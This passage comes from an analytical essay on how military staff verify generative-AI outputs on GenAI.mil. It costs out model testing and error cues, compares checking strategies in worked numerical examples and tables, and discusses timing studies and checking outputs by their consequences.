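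Updates may also come less often than once a month. With one update a quarter, the cue refreshers would take 4,000 hours a year. But an officer who uses all three model families on GenAI.mil might need three refreshers where a colleague who uses only one family needs one.

The department has not always met its 30-day target for new models. A Google executive said that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached GenAI.mil eight weeks after commercial customers got it, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). A delay like this doesn't reduce the number of updates unless the department skips some versions, but it gives trainers time to prepare. Testers who started on the commercial version in February could have had a card ready when the military version arrived in April. They would still have had to repeat some questions on GenAI.mil because the same model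 may run with different settings there.

Training offices tend to work more slowly than that. The Marine Corps reissues its catalogue of AI courses every quarter, according to the Semper Admin Portal's *SI and Data Management Training*. The catalogue includes 21 sessions recorded in 2024, which marines are advised to supplement with newer sources on current tools. A monthly card issued the same way could be out of date before anyone received it.

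### Testing each new model

Lessons on error cues also need testers. If they prepare 1,000 questions and spend ten minutes writing each one and settling the right answer, this takes about 167 hours, but only once. For each new model, marking the answers by hand at three minutes each takes another 50 hours. Studying the errors, trying further questions on each suspected pattern and writing the card might take 30 more. With three families of models updated monthly, the repeated work takes 80 × 3 × 12, or 2,880 hours a year, about one and a half full-time jobs.

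A single brigade could hardly spare those people. But the work takes the same time whether ten officers or half a million use the card. Divided among GenAI.mil's half a million "power users", 2,880 hours come to about 20 seconds each. Even if the department needed 50 sets of questions for different kinds of staff work, the total would be about 17 minutes per user a year, which strongly favours central testing.

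Software can reduce the hours further. A program can mark a fuel figure instantly, though it is less reliable on a summary. Stringham and colleagues consider automation essential for finding new failure patterns quickly and at scale. Their own tests of automatic methods had mixed results, so a person would still need to read the descriptions before they went on a card. They also warn that it could be too expensive to test how well people learn from lists made with several error thresholds. A department on a monthly schedule would probably have to settle on one threshold.

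Instructors who teach checking need some of this work too, because they must plant errors in practice drafts. But they can write those errors themselves, and officers are not left with wrong advice if a set of drafts is late.

### One hundred outputs

To see how checking slows decisions, suppose a staff has 100 outputs from a model, such as figures and statements in a set of estimates, and ten are wrong. Checking an output takes six minutes and catches 90 per cent of the errors in the outputs checked.

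If the staff checks every output, it spends 600 minutes and catches nine errors. If an error cue flags 20 outputs, of which six are wrong, checking only those 20 takes 120 minutes and catches 5.4 errors on average, or 60 per cent as many errors in 20 per cent of the time.

Then the model changes. It still makes ten errors, but only two are among the 20 outputs that the old cue flags.

| What the staff checks | Minutes | Errors caught | Minutes per error caught |
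|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600 | 9 | 67 |
| 20 flagged outputs, before the update | 120 | 5.4 | 22 |
| 20 flagged outputs, after the update | 120 | 1.8 | 67 |
| 20 outputs chosen at random | 120 | 1.8 | 67 |

After the update, the cue is no better than choosing at random. If only one error remained among the flagged outputs, the cue would be worse than random because it would steer officers away from the errors.

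The general rule follows from two quantities. Let c be the cue's coverage, the share of all errors that it flags, and let s be the share of all outputs that it flags. If there are E errors and a check catches a share d of those it meets, then:

errors caught with the cue = d·c·E

errors caught with the same number of random checks = d·s·E

The cue helps only while c is greater than s. Before the update, c was 0.6 and s was 0.2, so the cue caught three times as many errors as random checks would have. After the update, both were 0.2, so the cue did no better than random checks.

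A better model can change this result. Suppose the new model makes only five errors, two of them in flagged outputs. Staff still catch 1.8 errors, but coverage is now 40 per cent. That is twice the share of outputs flagged, so the cue is still useful. Trainers who count only the errors caught would wrongly conclude that the cue had stopped working. They also need to estimate the number of errors in unflagged outputs, which they can do with random checks.

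The rule assumes that all checks take equally long. If the flagged outputs needed 12 minutes each and the rest six, checking the flagged fifth would take a third of the total time, so coverage would have to exceed a third.

Before the update in this case, a staff that checks only the outputs flagged by the cue would miss four errors in the other 80. Checking those 80 as well would take 480 minutes and catch 3.6 of the errors, or 133 minutes for each error caught. The extra checking is worthwhile if any of the errors could stop the brigade, but not if they are all in routine summaries. Fatigue and combat stress would raise all these times, since a tired officer checks more slowly and misses more.

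### Timed experiments

Mozannar and colleagues timed the people in their experiments, which gives some idea of what cues cost in practice:

| Participants | Seconds per traffic-light image | Seconds per exam question |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 5.4 | 30.6 |
| With the AI, no lessons | 7.8 | 23.6 |
| With the AI, after lessons | 5.9 | 21.0 |
| With the AI and on-screen recommendations, no lessons | 8.7 | 29.5 |

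Lessons on the traffic-light program made people more accurate and about a quarter faster, saving them 1.8 seconds per image. If the ten lessons had taken a minute each, a participant would have saved that much time after about 330 images. Staff officers make slower and more varied decisions, but the comparison suggests that a short lesson can save more time than it takes when people often use what it teaches. On the exam questions, the saving of 2.6 seconds was small enough to be chance.

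On-screen recommendations slowed decisions instead, probably because people had one more thing to read and weigh. A cue that an officer has learned may therefore be quicker to use than one shown beside every answer, but the officer is also more likely to forget it.

The same timings give a rough idea of how much longer a decision takes with an independent estimate. On exam questions, people took 30.6 seconds to answer alone and 23.6 with the AI. Doing both in turn might take up to 54 seconds, more than twice as long as using the AI only. The true figure would probably be lower, because the person would already have read the question. People were faster without the AI on the traffic-light images, so using an AI doesn't always save time.

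In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested whether such delays are worth it by comparing ordinary AI advice with designs that forced people to think before accepting it. One design made people decide for themselves first, and another made them wait for the AI's answer. Across 199 participants, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the answer and an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A commander who introduces a compulsory estimate should expect complaints, but complaints alone wouldn't mean it had failed.

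The experiment with GPT-4.5 suggests that the extra time is wasted unless officers also have a rule for handling disagreements with the model. None of these experiments timed a staff officer checking a document, so the six-minute figure in the worked case is an assumption. Any headquarters could replace it by timing a few dozen of its own checks.

### Making checks cheaper

People check more when checking is easy. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in a 2023 study in which an AI suggested the way out of mazes. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's explanation made checking easy, and also when a correct answer paid more. They seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the possible gain. Mozannar and colleagues cite this study when they suggest that teams of people and AI often disappoint because verification takes too much effort.

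On this account, an officer who accepts an unchecked reference may have decided that checking it isn't worth the time. Lectures on vigilance won't make the document faster to find, but a better tool might. The Tinker workshop's example was a supervisor who has to page through a long instruction to settle a question about uniforms. An AI agent working from that document should return an answer with its source in seconds. If the answer links to the exact paragraph, the supervisor can check it in perhaps 30 seconds.

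At that speed, a staff could check all 100 outputs in 50 minutes. Even if such a quick check caught only half of the errors, it would catch five. Staff using the cue caught 5.4 in 120 minutes, and the cue worked only until the update. Spending money on links to sources may therefore help more than spending it on either kind of training, at least for outputs that have a source, but links won't help staff notice a shortage that the draft fails to mention.

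Easy checks are not enough, since the students in the aircraft simulation often skipped even a glance at a gauge. Officers given a link can also be tempted to confirm that the paragraph exists without reading it, so they still need practice checking sources.

### Checks that fit the time available

Staff can use the time a model saves to check its output. Captain Andrew Ward of the Pennsylvania Guard told National Guard Magazine that summarising 20 personnel packets used to take three hours and now takes about five minutes. If Ward spent six minutes checking each summary, the job would take 125 minutes, still 55 fewer than before. But finding out whether a summary has left something out can mean reading the whole packet, which took nine minutes under the old method. Twenty such checks would bring the total to 185 minutes, five more than the job took without the model.

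AI saves more time in planning. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* reports that in a staff college wargame, AI produced results that would typically have taken a staff hours of calculation and analysis. A staff that saves several hours can use one of them to examine the assumptions behind the results.

Whether it will do so depends partly on what its superiors measure. In the January memorandum from the Department of War, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and ordered monthly reporting of cycle times for the department's leading AI projects, which include GenAI.mil. He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth was writing about adopting AI, not about fuel estimates, but an officer whose unit reports cycle times still has a reason to skip a check, because the report will include the time the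 check took and may not show any error it prevented.

The time before somebody acts on an output limits the choice of check:

| Time before the output is used | What an officer can do |
|---|---|
| Seconds | Look for a known error cue, or compare the answer with a figure prepared earlier |
| A few minutes | Open one source or recalculate one figure |
| An hour or two | Check the important and flagged lines, plus a few at random |
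| A day or more | Have another officer make an independent estimate, and look for evidence against the plan |

When there are only seconds to decide, a verification habit helps mainly through work done beforehand. In the morning, the logistics officer can calculate how much fuel the brigade uses in a day of cross-country movement. If a model proposes a sudden change of route that afternoon, the officer can judge its fuel figure at a glance. Staff can't prepare in the same way for a surprising claim about the enemy. If such a claim could lead to an attack and nobody has time to check it, the commander has to decide whether to act on it as an unverified report.

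Checking can also delay a decision by less time than the work takes. Checking all 100 outputs takes one officer ten hours, but four officers can do it in two and a half. An independent estimate causes no delay if it is made while the staff is still waiting for the model's input. A commander often has time for more checking than the total hours suggest, as long as the checks don't all come at the end.

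### Checking by consequence

An officer with time for 20 checks can also choose the outputs where an error would do the most harm. Chapa, an Air Force officer, explained why in the 2021 essay *Trust and Tech*. If a program misreads receipts for travel vouchers, the office loses some time. If it ranks people wrongly for a promotion board, the wrong people may advance. In combat, a program that confuses civilian and military traffic may give a commander a false picture of the battlefield, even if it isn't directly connected to a weapon.

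Suppose 20 of the 100 outputs are important and contain two of the ten errors. If a minor error does 1 unit of harm and an important error does 20, the total harm is 2 × 20 + 8 × 1, or 48 units. Suppose also that the cue flags important and minor errors equally well.

| How the staff chooses 20 outputs | Errors caught before the update | Harm prevented before the update | Harm prevented after the update |
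|---|---|---|---|
| By consequence | 1.8 | 75% | 75% |
| By the error cue | 5.4 | 54% | 18% |
| At random | 1.8 | 18% | 18% |

Checking by consequence catches no more errors than choosing what to check at random, so a test that only counted errors would show no benefit. But it prevents more harm than the cue, even before the update, and with these numbers it does so whenever an important error is more than six times as harmful as a minor one. The update doesn't affect it because a wrong fuel total does the same harm whichever model produced it.

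The method requires officers to recognise which lines are important. That is easy for the fuel total but harder for a summary sentence that another section will later base a plan on. Chapa's traffic program illustrates the difficulty, since its output influences decisions but is not itself a decision. The commander or executive officer could help by naming the important lines before the work starts, while people still have time to think about them.

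A cue is still useful for deciding which outputs to check first. If it also flags a fifth of the 20 important outputs, the officer can start with those four. Before the update, checking them takes 24 minutes and catches on average 1.2 of the two important errors. The officer can then check the other 16. If the model has changed and the cue is out of date, an officer with time for all 20 will still check every one, but in a worse order.
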